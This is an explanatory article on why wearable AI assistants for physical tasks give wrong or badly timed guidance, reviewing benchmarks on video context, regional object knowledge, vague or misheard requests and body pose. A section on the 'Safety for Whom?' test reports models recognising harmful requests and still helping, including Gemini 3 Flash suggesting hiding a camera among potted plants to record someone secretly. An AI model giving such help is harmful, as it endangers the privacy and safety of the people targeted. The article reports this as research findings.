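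The mug pizza shows how this happens. About three minutes in, the reference message is a warning to use a clean, dry measuring spoon for the salt. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead told the cook to add baking soda, Doubao-Seed-1.8 moved on to the mozzarella, and GPT-5.2 gave no message. Two minutes later, as the cook reached for the sauce, the reference message is to use marinara, not salsa. Doubao-Seed-1.8 congratulated the cook on having picked up the pizza sauce, by default treating what the recipe required as already done.

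The reference dialogues may account for some of these misses. A language model wrote the dialogues from the action labels of four older video collections, not from the 60-second clip that a tested model receives, so some of the corrections may depend on details that aren't visible in the clip.

### More video, and a history with mistakes in it

If lost task progress causes some of the errors, longer video should reduce them. Liu and colleagues tested three video lengths with Gemini 3 Pro. The middle columns give shares of all queries.

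| Video before each query | Unneeded messages | Missed messages | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 23.1% | 22.8% | 40.3 |
| 60 seconds | 19.0% | 22.0% | 44.8 |
| 120 seconds | 16.7% | 21.9% | 47.6 |

The overall score rose each time, but almost all of the gain came from fewer unneeded messages. Gemini 3 Pro missed about as many messages with two minutes of video as with 30 seconds. The extra context seems to have helped it recognise when a step was still under way and needed no comment, but helped much less with noticing when the user needed help.

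The written history made a bigger difference. In the main test, the earlier messages in the prompt came from the reference dialogue, so they were always correct. On a sample of 100 videos, Liu and colleagues replaced them with each model's own earlier messages. Gemini 3 Pro's alignment score fell from 35.7 to 28.0, GPT-5.2's from 32.8 to 21.6 and Doubao-Seed-1.8's from 36.9 to 20.0. Doubao-Seed-1.8 also sent far fewer messages, and its missed messages rose from 6.1 to 50.9 per cent of all queries.

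Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to early mistakes that build up in the history. Performance probably also drops because replacing the correct history removes a written record of progress. If the last correct message was "now add the salt", the model can infer that the flour and baking powder are already in the mug without having seen either. An assistant in someone's kitchen has only its own messages to go on, so the lower figures are the better guide to real use.

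### Scores that need no video

Chen checked GuideMe's overall score in November 2026 and found that a system that never speaks would get 43.7, which matches or beats 11 of the 13 published results. In the table above, Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than that with 30 seconds of video and only 3.9 points higher with 120 seconds. The comparison between the three video lengths still holds, since the model and the scoring were the same. The alignment scores don't have this problem, because a system that produces no messages gets zero on them.

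Two cooking tests, QICD and Ego-MC-Bench, have a similar problem. Both measure whether a model confirms finished steps on time and raises an alarm when the cook makes a mistake. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the video, raises an alarm 25 seconds into every step and declares the step complete at 30 seconds. On Ego-MC-Bench, its F1 score for mistakes was 0.373, above the best published result of 0.27. But the rule never confirmed a correctly performed step on time, so Chen then compared models with the best combination of both measures that any such blind rule could reach.

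The newest model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-Max, narrowly beat the blind rules on Ego-MC-Bench and lost to them on QICD. Its main fault was false alarms, which it raised on 52.9 per cent of the correctly performed steps. The difficulty that GuideMe found in Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 therefore persists in at least one newer model.

Chen tested whether a model reads progress from the video at all by comparing pairs of moments from the same recording. Both moments came equally long after the start of a step, but one step was finished and the other wasn't, so guessing from elapsed time alone would be right half the time. A rule that also used the typical length of each step was right 65 per cent of the time. Qwen3-VL-2B without extra training was hardly better, at 66 per cent. After training that included pairs of this kind, it reached 90 to 92 per cent.

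Ordinary training on the same cooking videos did about as well as the pairs on finished steps. The pairs helped more with mistakes, raising accuracy from 63–67 per cent to 75–77 per cent.

Even then, well-timed alarms often named the wrong mistake. Chen read 25 of the alarms scored as correct. Nine named the actual mistake, three named part of it and 13 named a different one. In those 13 cases, an assistant would interrupt the cook at the right moment but tell them to fix something that wasn't wrong.

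### Recognising a mistake in a single step

In the multiple-choice part of *EgoErrorVQA* (Li, Li and colleagues, August 2026), the model receives the written procedure, frames from one step and definitions of eight types of error. It only has to answer whether that step contains an error and, if so, which type, so it doesn't have to decide when to speak. The roughly 1,850 samples come from cooking, handicrafts, putting up a tent and assembling toy cars.

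GPT-4o had the best F1 score of the models tested, 20.8, compared with 73.1 for people. The other proprietary models were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models tested are well behind today's, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the scores, which don't show what the best current models can do.

Several models gave mostly the same verdict, largely regardless of what the person in the video did. EgoGPT, a model trained on first-person footage, accepted 94.0 per cent of the correct steps but identified almost none of the errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B marked nearly every step as wrong, accepting only 4.5 per cent of the correct ones.

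Omissions were especially hard to detect. GPT-4o identified 26.8 per cent of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash 8.9 per cent, while most of the open models found none or nearly none. An omission leaves nothing to see at the moment it happens. If someone makes a ham sandwich and forgets the ham, the clip of them closing the sandwich may look normal. The evidence is that none of the earlier steps included ham.

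When Li and colleagues raised the number of frames from 8 to 32, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's F1 score rose only from 18.2 to 19.7, which suggests that a shortage of frames was not the main problem. Changing the procedure helped about as much with the original eight frames. The model first found the relevant step in the written instructions, then described the clip in words, then compared the two and gave a verdict. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score to 19.8 and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 15.5 to 19.3. Without the description stage, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell to 16.5.

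These gains are small compared with the gap between models and people. But the frames were the same, so the improvement must have come from better use of evidence the models already had.

### Out of view, or in view and unused

A wider lens or a longer video history can correct a wrong instruction only if the decisive evidence was missing from the model's input. If the evidence was there and the model failed to use it, more video may only add details that it also fails to use.

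An ablation is the clearest way to tell whether the evidence was missing from the input or the model failed to use it. Widening the frame removed the wrong "shake" instruction, so the missing evidence was outside the crop. A golf task from Ho and colleagues suggests the second kind of failure. The golfer's right hand was already on the club, and the left hand still had to go there. When the researchers withheld the body-pose data, the system still had the photograph, but it treated both hands as already on the club and gave no instruction. If the photograph showed the free hand clearly, GPT-4.1 failed to use evidence in its input.

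Chen ran a similar test on whole videos, keeping the instructions and timing but replacing each video with another recording, of the same recipe where one existed. The specially trained model's rate of confirming steps on time fell from 41.2 to 13.4 per cent, so it had been relying on the video. With black frames, it raised no alarms and confirmed no steps. A version trained without the paired examples still raised 109 false alarms on black frames, which can't have been based on anything in the video. Tests like these show whether a model uses the video in general, but not whether it used the detail that mattered in a particular case.

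That requires recording when the detail came into view. In *FLUID*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for 115 sessions in which a human instructor guided another person while watching through that person's camera. For each unprompted intervention, they marked the first sign of a need, the moment there was enough evidence to be sure, and the last moment when speaking would still be useful. They also excluded guidance that relied on knowledge the instructor couldn't have got from the camera view, the conversation or the task instructions. Language models drafted these marks, and people checked all of them in one of the two collections and about 10 per cent in the other.

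Zhao and colleagues use the marks to score timing, but the marks could also sort errors by cause. A model that gives a wrong instruction before the evidence appears has guessed, while one that does so long after the evidence appears, with it still in the input, has misread or ignored it. GuideMe has no such marks, so nobody can tell how much of Gemini 3 Pro's fall from 42.0 to 33.8 comes from each cause.

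Whether context is missing depends on what the model received, which may be less than the camera recorded. If a cook adds salt and asks four minutes later whether the sauce needs any, the camera recorded this, but a model that receives only the last 60 seconds of video does not have that footage. Unless an earlier message mentions the salt, the model is missing context, just as it would be if the pan were outside the frame.

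## Missing location: objects that work differently from region to region

A photograph can be sharp, complete and recent and still not show how an object works. The tilt-turn window, common in Germany and other parts of Europe, has one handle and opens in two ways. When the handle points down, the window is locked. Turning the handle sideways lets the whole window swing inwards like a door. Turning it straight up lets only the top tip inwards, which airs the room through a narrow gap. When closed, the window looks much like any other with a handle.

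In a demonstration by Ho and colleagues, a traveller asks their muscle-stimulation system to help her open such a window "for ventilation". The system runs GPT-4.1 and receives the photograph and the location "Germany". It plans to close her fingers on the handle, turn it upwards (a half-turn, further than a wrist can rotate by itself) and pull. In an appendix comparing the instructions generated with and without the location, the system identified the window as a tilt-turn window when it had the location, but otherwise treated it as a casement window, the more ordinary kind that only swings on hinges at one side.

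A wearer might not notice this mistake at first, because turning the handle sideways does open a tilt-turn window, though not in the way she wanted. She might then push when she should pull, because many casement windows open outwards and a tilt-turn window opens inwards.

Ho and colleagues chose this single pair of outputs as an illustration, so it doesn't measure how often location changes an instruction. Their ablation doesn't measure this either, because it removed the location together with the photograph, the object labels and the wording of the request. In this example, "Germany" helps to identify the type of window, but the upward position is right because the request says "for ventilation".

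### When a country name changes the answer

Location helps when two mechanisms look alike in the image and one of them is much more common in some regions than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the details visible in a photograph are three times as likely with a tilt-turn window as with a casement. Bayes' rule then gives these results:

| Location in the prompt | Tilt-turn windows among windows there | Chance of tilt-turn after seeing the photograph |
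|---|---|---|
| United States | 5% | 14% |
| None | 20% | 43% |
| Germany | 80% | 92% |

Without a location, a casement is still the more likely answer, even though the photograph fits a tilt-and-turn window better. Adding "Germany" makes tilt-and-turn more likely. If the photograph showed the top of the window already tipped inwards, the location would add almost nothing, because a casement can't tip that way.

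A wrong regional default can be much more serious with electrical wiring. A black wire in an American house is normally live. In a British house wired before the colours changed in the mid-2000s, black is normally neutral and red is live, while newer British wiring uses brown for live and blue for neutral. An assistant that applies the older British rule in an American house would tell the wearer that a live wire is neutral. In Britain, the assistant would also need to know the age of the wiring, and even then a previous owner may not have followed the rules. The safe instruction is to switch off the supply and test the wire, whatever its colour.

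Mains voltage also differs by region. Sockets supply about 120 volts in the United States and 230 volts in Germany. "Use a plug adapter" is good advice for a phone charger rated for 100 to 240 volts, but a hairdryer made only for 120 volts would draw nearly four times its intended power from a German socket, since power rises with the square of the voltage. A camera image can show the appliance's rating, but the assistant needs the location to determine the socket's voltage.

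The same object can also have different uses. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) relabels photographs of household objects from 63 countries by use. Charcoal appears as a cooking fuel in a home in Togo and as a tooth cleaner in one in Malawi. The country is a clue to the object's use, just as a pan is a clue that a spray can holds cooking oil rather than paint. It's a weaker clue, though, because people in Malawi cook with charcoal too.

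### Whether the model knows what is usual there

Adding a country to the prompt is useful only if the model knows how things work in that country. Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *BLEnD-Vis*, tested this kind of knowledge with 12 vision-language models and multiple-choice questions about food, sport, family life and other everyday matters in 16 regions. In one format, the question names a region and the model picks the item or practice that belongs there. In another, the model sees an AI-generated picture of the item and picks the region. Random guessing would get 25 per cent. These are averages across the 12 models for half of the regions:

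| Region | Region given, choose the item | Picture given, choose the region |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.9% | 80.9% |
| United Kingdom | 66.0% | 81.2% |
| China | 61.9% | 82.2% |
| Indonesia | 52.8% | 73.5% |
| Iran | 52.1% | 70.3% |
| North Korea | 49.5% | 55.5% |
| Algeria | 50.7% | 53.3% |
| Ethiopia | 43.8% | 64.7% |

The first column is closer to a wearable assistant's task of working out what is usual in a given location. The models scored lowest there on Ethiopia, so adding "Ethiopia" to a prompt would probably help them less than adding "United Kingdom". GPT-4o scored highest overall, with 69.6 per cent when given the region and 92.0 per cent when given the picture. Many of the other models were small, and all 12 are well behind current models.

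Newer models still show a regional gap, at least in text. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' answers with those of people in 90 societies. For both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the average correlation was 0.86 in Western societies and 0.76 in African ones. A correlation of 0.76 is still fairly high, so these models know a good deal about everyday life in African societies, but less than about life in the West.

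Training data are a likely cause. Nwatu and colleagues searched the category lists of seven well-known image datasets for the 100 objects that appeared least often in their own collection, such as calabashes and earthen pots. ImageNet had eight of them, COCO had two, and 34 were in none of the seven. Some datasets also group different objects under one Western label. Dollar Street, the collection that Nwatu and colleagues relabelled, filed clay pots and cooler boxes under "refrigerator". A model trained on such labels could correctly identify a clay pot as a way to keep food cool and still give instructions for an appliance with a door and a thermostat.

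Models sometimes seem to lack cultural knowledge when they have actually misread the image. In *NormViz* (2026), a test of cultural reasoning about images, Molmo 2 8B's score rose from 5.0 to 30.1 per cent when the prompt included written descriptions of the images. Telling a model the location would do little to correct this kind of error.

### The countries that models fall back on

When models get the region wrong, they tend to name the same countries repeatedly. In *World in a Frame*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name dishes and the countries most closely associated with them. When the dish was shown on a plain background, the models often assigned African and Asian food to India or China, and European and North American food to the United States.

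*Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (Irawan, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with food, traditional clothing and musical instruments from 57 countries. The researchers added misleading flags and landmarks to the pictures, then looked separately at the wrong answers that didn't match the misleading country. GPT-5 named India in 9.1 per cent of these, China in 6.7 per cent and Japan in 3.0 per cent. India and China were also among the top three wrong answers for every other model tested. The researchers suggest that the training data contain unusually many captioned images from these countries.

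A model's default for each kind of object depends on which examples dominate its training data, so "Western bias" is too simple a description. A model may guess India or China for an unfamiliar dish and still assume an ordinary casement for an unfamiliar window. Nobody has mapped these defaults for windows, taps, locks or stoves. The tests above cover what something is, where it comes from or what people usually do, so a high score on them doesn't show that a model can explain how to work an object.

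### An early measurement of what location adds

An older experiment, *OmniActions* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024), did separate location from other context. For five days, 39 people kept a diary of things they saw or heard and wanted to act on with their phones. GPT-4 received a text description of each entry and predicted three likely actions out of 17 types, such as sharing something, saving it or searching for it online. Its accuracy was 52.5 per cent without further context, 55.2 per cent with the person's location and 64.9 per cent with their activity.

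These figures don't apply to physical guidance, because OmniActions deals with uncertainty about what the person wants. Li and colleagues give the example of a shampoo bottle, which someone might want to compare on price in a drugstore but reorder at home. "Location" here means a kind of place, and it helps predict the person's goal. With the tilt-turn window, the wearer has already stated her goal, and the country she is in helps predict how the window works.

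Mistakes also do less harm in OmniActions because its prototype showed a short menu, and the user could ignore the wrong suggestions or open a longer list. A muscle-stimulation system carries out one plan at a time, so a correct movement ranked second or third doesn't help the wearer until the first one has failed.

### When the location misleads

Location is only a clue to the type of object, and even an accurate location can mislead. A homeowner in Chicago can import a German window, and a family that moves abroad may take its appliances along. The reported location can also be wrong. A phone may still report the last place it had a signal, a virtual private network can make an internet connection appear to come from another country, and some apps deliberately falsify GPS readings. With the invented numbers above, telling the model that a wearer in the United States is in Germany would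 raise the probability it gives to a tilt-turn window from 14 to 92 per cent for the same photograph.

Location cues in an image can also mislead models. When Irawan and colleagues pasted a small foreign flag into a corner of the image, accuracy fell by up to 18.4 per cent. A landmark lowered it by up to 6.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues found that placing a dish in front of a street or landmark lowered accuracy in naming the dish's country by up to 14 percentage points. An assistant could likewise mistake an Italian coffee machine for a Japanese one because it is in a Japanese kitchen.

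A written location may have even more influence, since models sometimes rely on text over an image. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), accuracy on questions that the models had first answered correctly fell by an average of more than 48 per cent after one round of persuasive text that contradicted the picture. The effect of a line reading "Location: Germany" is probably smaller, because it doesn't contradict the photograph.

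Zhang and Wang (2026), in *GeoContext*, tested something closer to an ordinary location line. They asked five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, where street photographs from 30 cities were taken. Some prompts added a true but vague hint, "I took this photo near X", where X was between 0.5 and 6 kilometres away. The models had to name a place rather than answer "unknown".

The models repeated the hint as their answer about as often when it was far from the true spot (24.6 per cent) as when it was near (27.4 per cent). The prompt didn't give the distance, so the models could judge it only from the photograph. When the photographs contained few usable clues, the typical answer was as far from the true spot as the hint was, at least for hints within 3 kilometres. When the photographs were more informative, the answers were much closer. But even with these photographs, a nearby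 hint made Gemini 3.6 Flash about 8 points less accurate than no hint. Claude Opus 5 showed no clear change.

Zhang and Wang then warned the models that the user's location might be wrong and told them to rely mainly on what they could see. The models repeated the hint less often in both groups of photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on the informative photographs and didn't clearly change on the others. Making three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence first had no clear effect in either group.

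In a second test, the models had to judge whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. They accepted 37.7 per cent of the false claims, mostly with a stated confidence of at least 0.8. Claude Opus 5 accepted only 13.1 per cent, but it also rejected more than half of the true claims. When Zhang and Wang substituted photographs from another continent, the five models together accepted 5.0 per cent of the claims.

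That last result is mildly encouraging for wearable assistants, because getting the continent wrong is a more relevant mistake for them than getting the street wrong. But the photographs showed streets, so the models could check the claim against buildings, signs and vehicles. A close-up of a window handle shows none of these, so it is more like the uninformative photographs in the first test, where the models relied on the hint and a warning didn't make them more accurate.

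## Vague spoken requests: unclear goals and unclear references

Ho and colleagues gave their muscle-stimulation system a first-person photograph of a bicycle's handlebar and the request "EMS help me". The system, running GPT-4.1, generated instructions for braking. When the request was "help me disengage from the bike cleat", it generated instructions for unclipping the rider's shoe from the pedal.

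A cleat is a fitting on the sole of a cycling shoe that locks into the pedal until the rider twists her heel. In the full demonstration, the rider is wearing these shoes for the first time. Her left foot is on the ground, but her right shoe is locked in and she can't get it out. After she names the cleat, the system announces that it will move her right foot, then stimulates a calf muscle to twist her ankle.

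Braking wouldn't have helped her, but it is a reasonable guess from the photograph, where the handlebar is the main object in view. "Help me" didn't specify a goal or refer to the pedal, so GPT-4.1 inferred a goal from the image, which led it to the wrong part of the bicycle.

Leaving out the goal is risky mainly when the scene could fit several goals. "Help me" was enough to convey that the traveller wanted to open the pill bottle, since there is little else to do with a closed bottle in one's hand. A cyclist who said the same thing might want to brake, change gear or get off.

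As with the spray can and the window, this comparison has one output for each version. The longer request also adds both a goal (to disengage) and an object (the cleat), so the comparison doesn't show which one made the difference. "My foot is stuck" would be a useful third version, because a beginner may not know the word "cleat".

### Four gaps in a request

A spoken request may not state a goal, may refer to an object only as "this" or "that", or may leave out a constraint such as a weak grip or a preferred hand. Speech recognition may also drop words. The first row below is the case from Ho and colleagues, and the others are invented examples with the same rider.

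| What the rider says | What the words leave open | A likely wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| "Help me" | The goal | "Squeeze the brake lever" |
| "How do I loosen this?", pointing at a screw on the pedal | The object | "Turn the bolt on the handlebar" |
| "Help me unclip", without mentioning a sore knee | The constraint | "Twist your heel sharply outwards" |
| "Help me unclip", transcribed as "help me clip in" | Nothing, but the words are wrong | "Press your foot down until it clicks" |

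When the goal is missing, the model gives good instructions for a different task. When "this" is unclear, it gives the right kind of action for the wrong object. When the constraint is missing, the task and object are right but the movement doesn't suit the person, who might do better to open the shoe and slide her foot out. Speech recognition can cause any of these errors, and it can also reverse the request, as in the last row. A reversed request is the hardest for a model to detect because the transcript looks complete.

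### Why people say so little

For *SpeechLess*, Kim, Jadeja and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to wear Meta's Ray-Ban glasses for at least six hours a day for a week. The participants avoided speaking to the glasses in libraries, classrooms and offices, even when they wanted help. Some found it tiresome to repeat "Hey Meta" before each question, and some disliked the attention they got when talking to the glasses in public. The paper reports that nine participants avoided speaking in such places, although only eight took part. Its counts therefore can't all be right, and the study is better evidence of people's reasons for keeping quiet than of how common this is.

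Kim and colleagues then built an assistant for people who prefer short requests. It stores each request with the place, time, activity and object, and uses these records to complete later requests. At a familiar stop, for example, it expands "M11 bus?" to "When does the next M11 bus arrive?"

In a laboratory test, 18 people wearing a headset asked for information in full sentences, in a few keywords, or by pressing a button without speaking. The assistant, which uses one of OpenAI's GPT models, succeeded 95.4 per cent of the time with full sentences, 86.7 per cent with keywords and 83.3 per cent with the button alone. Keyword requests used about half as many words as full sentences but failed nearly three times as often.

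Many participants thought this a fair trade. On a task that involved recalling earlier notes, they rated the mental demand of full sentences at 48 out of 100 and of keywords at 25. Seven liked keywords best, six preferred full sentences and five preferred silence. One participant, though, found it annoying to have to think of the most effective keyword.

These success rates probably overstate how well an assistant would handle short requests for physical help. Kim and colleagues had loaded the assistant with 45 records for each invented user, while someone stuck in an unfamiliar pedal has made no earlier request that the assistant could use. Silent requests also failed when more than one record fitted the same place, the same problem as in the bicycle example.

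People doing physical tasks have further reasons to be brief, since their hands and attention are busy and they may not know what a part is called. Requests like "Help me" are therefore normal, and a developer who tests an assistant only with fully worded requests will overestimate how well it works.

### Inferring the goal from everything else

If people leave out the goal, a model has to infer it from the rest of its input. Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*, built a test called WAGIBench to measure how well models do this. It gives the model no request at all. Instead, the model receives up to four kinds of context:

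- vision, from first-person video
- audio, as a transcript of any speech
- digital context, the contents of seven apps such as a calendar, messages and notes
- longer-term context, text descriptions of up to five earlier recordings of the same person

The team wrote 165 short scripts, each with a known goal, and 348 people acted them out while wearing smart glasses. In one script, the wearer puts an object in a recycling bin and then turns to a different type of object, and the goal is to look up whether the second object can be recycled. The 3,477 recordings total 29 hours. Language models generated fictional app contents, partly to protect the participants' privacy.

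Veerabadran and colleagues scored the models in two ways. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks the goal from four options, so guessing would earn 25 per cent. In the other version, it writes the goal itself, and another language model gives the answer 1 if it is very relevant, 0.5 if it is borderline and 0 if it is irrelevant. These are the average scores with all four inputs:

| Model | Parameters | Multiple choice | Written goal |
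|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 | 2 billion | 44.2% | 21.3% |
| InternVL2.5 | 8 billion | 67.4% | 35.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 78 billion | 86.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3 billion | 71.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 72 billion | 87.6% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 11 billion | 43.1% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | not published | 87.7% | 55.0% |

Within each model family, larger models did better. On a subset of the recordings, with closely related options, people chose correctly 93 per cent of the time and the best model did so 84 per cent of the time.

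The right-hand column is more relevant to a wearable assistant, which doesn't get a list of four possible goals. GPT-4.1 scored 33 points lower when it had to write the goal itself. Its 55 per cent score includes half marks, so it doesn't mean that 55 per cent of the goals were clearly right. All these models are well behind today's, and larger models scored higher, which suggests that newer ones would also do better.

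Veerabadran and colleagues took the recordings in which a second input mattered and compared video alone with video plus that input. Adding the input raised scores by up to 35 per cent on multiple choice and 30 per cent on written goals. Speech helped most. App contents and earlier recordings helped less, apparently because most of their content was irrelevant to the goal. Keeping only the relevant material raised scores by up to a further 12 per cent for app contents and 5.6 per cent for earlier recordings. The irrelevant material interfered with small and medium models but had little effect on large ones.

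This is a reason for assistant designers to choose context carefully, especially if a small model has to run on the glasses. Adding the wearer's whole calendar to the request "help me" could make a small model's guess worse.

WAGIBench tests only the first half of the bicycle problem, inferring the goal. About two thirds of its goals are searches, and the rest are actions such as setting a timer or sending a message, so a model could infer every goal and still describe the wrong movements. Its participants also followed scripts that contained the necessary clues, which real scenes may lack.

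### "This" and "that"

Someone who asks "How do I use this?" is often pointing at the object too. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell what a hand is pointing at. Their test, EgoPoint-Bench, consists of questions about the pointed-at object in computer-generated rooms and in real photographs from smart glasses. Gemini 3 Pro scored 62.3 per cent and GPT-5.2 Instant 59.3 per cent, compared with 95.9 per cent for people.

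The researchers went through 400 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. In most of them, the model had either chosen an object right beside the finger or ignored the finger and chosen something that stood out. In one photograph that both models got wrong, the wearer points at a white jacket, but from the camera's angle the fingertip appears closer to a brown one.

A clearer request made little difference. On the real photographs, Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.6 per cent when the question referred to "the object I am pointing at" and 72.8 per cent when it used a word such as "this". The model presumably understood both wordings but failed to trace the line from the finger to the object.

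Many of these errors are misreadings rather than cases of missing context, since the finger was in the picture. Further training on the computer-generated scenes alone raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the real photographs from 58 to 72 per cent, which supports this view. If the wearer doesn't point, or the hand is outside the frame, the evidence is missing and training can't recover it.

Video has the same problem. Choi, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?*, describe a clip in which the person wearing the camera points at two black pots and asks about their colours. GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-32B both answered that the colours were different. Choi and colleagues argue that models often don't recognise that such a question is ambiguous without the gesture. They built a 14-billion-parameter model that also receives the positions of 21 points on the hand in each frame. It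 answered 68.1 per cent of questions correctly, 5.4 percentage points more than InternVL3-14B, which is the same size but receives only the video and the question.

These errors also occur in complete assistants. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) reports that its smart-glasses assistant most often failed by misperceiving the scene or misunderstanding what the user wanted, including by misinterpreting words like "this". Poor light and fast head movements made both problems worse.

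In physical guidance, instructions for the wrong object can be worse than an unhelpful answer. If the wearer points at one of two valves under a leaking sink and asks how to close "this", correct instructions for the other valve could leave the leak running.

### Constraints that nobody mentions

People rarely state facts about themselves that they take for granted. A left-handed cook who asks how to remove an avocado's stone is unlikely to mention being left-handed. About 10.5 per cent of people are left-handed, so a model that writes for right-handers by default will suit about nine users in ten.

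A photograph can show some constraints, such as which hand already holds the tool, but it can't show that a hand has a weak grip. The stored preferences in Ho and colleagues' system help with lasting constraints like this. They can't cover a wrist that the wearer sprained this morning, and a setting saved for an injury can keep influencing instructions after the injury has healed.

People with poor eyesight need instructions to change even more. *Lost in Instructions* (2026) examined how blind people use product manuals and AI-rewritten versions of them. Participants wanted each step to contain one action, with its direction, how to tell it had worked and, for assembly, how much force to use. They also wanted to be told before each step which way the object was facing, because "left" and "right" are otherwise ambiguous.

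Few people would include all that in a spoken request. Without information that the user is blind, a model will probably give steps that require sight, such as "line up the red arrows". The user couldn't follow that instruction, even though it would be correct for the product.

### Words lost in speech recognition

The model can also receive an incorrect transcript of the rider's request, even when what she said was clear. Speech recognition on smart glasses is hard because the background noise keeps changing and people talk over each other (*The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge*, 2026). A bystander's words can end up in the transcript.

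*Say It or Grab It?* (2026) measured how accurately a voice-controlled mixed-reality system transcribed and interpreted commands. Meta's speech software transcribed 49.1 per cent of commands correctly, 37.4 per cent partly correctly and 13.5 per cent completely wrong. A language model then interpreted the transcripts. When it was confident enough to act without asking the user to clarify, it identified the right objective 96.0 per cent of the time.

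That is an impressive recovery, but the figure leaves out the commands the model was unsure about. All the commands were also about the layout of virtual displays, which limits what a garbled one could mean. A language model repairs a transcript much as it fills other gaps, so it may turn an unusual request into a common one.

When the transcript is empty, the model has no spoken request to interpret. In one WAGIBench recording, a man says he is looking for his keys, but the transcript was blank, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B inferred the wrong goal.

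*Gazeify Then Voiceify* (2026) tested a system that lets people select an object by looking at it and correct the selection by voice. The paper attributes 21 errors to speech recognition and 104 to the software failing to detect the object. Many of the errors in understanding spoken corrections came from unclear commands.

No one knows how often misheard words lead to wrong muscle movements. In their user study, Ho and colleagues had an experimenter listen to participants and trigger prepared instructions, so that speech recognition errors wouldn't affect the results.

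### When the words sound harmless

A vague request can leave a danger unstated, as well as a goal. Someone who asks "How do I get this lid off?" about a jam jar needs ordinary instructions, but someone who asks it about a pressure cooker that is still hissing needs a warning. The model needs both the request and the video to recognize the danger, because the request doesn't mention the pressure and the video alone doesn't show that the wearer is about to open the pot.

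Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, tested whether models can combine speech and video. They paired first-person clips with 2,902 harmful spoken requests and asked each model what the user intended to do and whether it could hurt anyone. They treated the speech as the main evidence of the intended action and used the video to determine which object, person or place the words referred to. To get credit for identifying the harm, a model had to identify enough of who would be affected, how, and with what result.

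| Model | Intended action | Harm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 94.5% | 86.9% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.4% | 78.5% | 70.7% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 76.0% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 75.3% | 37.4% | 31.2% |
| VITA-1.5 | 33.7% | 31.7% | 13.7% |

The small open model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B usually identified the action but not the harm, so a model can understand a request correctly and still miss the risk. VITA-1.5, another open model, often failed to identify the action. The requests were in clear synthetic speech, so real recordings would probably be harder.

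All nine models evaluated on this part of the test did worst when the wearer was at risk. Gemini 3 Flash identified both the action and the harm in 84.4 per cent of requests that endangered someone visible in the video, but in 46.8 per cent of those that endangered the wearer. For Muse Spark 1.2, the figures were 92.4 and 65.0 per cent. Han and colleagues suggest that models may treat a risk to the wearer as the wearer's own choice. Another possible reason is that the video usually shows no part of the wearer except the hands.

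Vague requests also made the victim harder to identify. Every model did best when the victim was visible, less well when the request only mentioned the victim, and worst when neither the request nor the video indicated who the victim was. Even in that last case, the models identified the intended action about as often as in the others.

Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe help with about half of the requests it had identified as dangerous. When asked about secretly recording someone, it correctly described the harm to that person's privacy, then suggested hiding the camera among potted plants. Every request in the test was harmful, so the results don't show how often the models would wrongly flag harmless ones.

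## Missing body pose: wrong hand, wrong limb, wrong starting position

How a hand must move to reach a handle depends on where the hand starts. Without the wearer's pose, a model has to assume a starting position, and often which hand or foot to use.

### The same goal from different starting positions

Suppose a wearer wants to grip a horizontal bar from above, so her palm has to face down. The assistant assumes that her thumb is pointing up and tells her to roll it inwards by 90 degrees. The result depends on how she is really holding her forearm:

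| Forearm at the start | Turn she needs | Result of rolling the thumb inwards by 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Palm down | None | The forearm is already near its limit and can't follow |
| Thumb up | 90 degrees | Palm down, ready to grip |
| Palm up | 180 degrees | Thumb up, still a quarter-turn short |

In general, let s be the real starting angle, s′ the angle the model assumes and t the target. The model prescribes a turn of t − s′, so the limb ends at

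s + (t − s′) = t + (s − s′)

The limb misses the target by exactly the error in the assumed starting position, unless a joint reaches its limit first. In the last row, that error is 90 degrees.

"Turn your palm to face the floor" would avoid the problem, because it names the end position and the wearer can feel how far she has to turn. A muscle-stimulation command can't leave that judgment to the wearer. In the system built by Ho and colleagues, a command specifies an amount of movement, such as 45 degrees at the wrist, which has to be worked out from the current pose.

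Ho and colleagues illustrate the effect of pose data with two sets of instructions for reaching a handle, which their system generated with GPT-4.1. The instructions generated without pose data don't direct the wearer's hands towards the handle, while those generated with it include turning the forearm so that the hand can reach the handle from its current position.

The version without pose left out a movement instead of giving a wrong one. This may be because written instructions tend to begin with "turn the handle", since readers can reach a handle without help. A model trained on them would assume by default that the hand is already in place. The earlier golf task fits this explanation, because the system without pose data treated both hands as already on the club. But the handle comparison is a single pair of outputs, so it doesn't show how often pose makes this difference.

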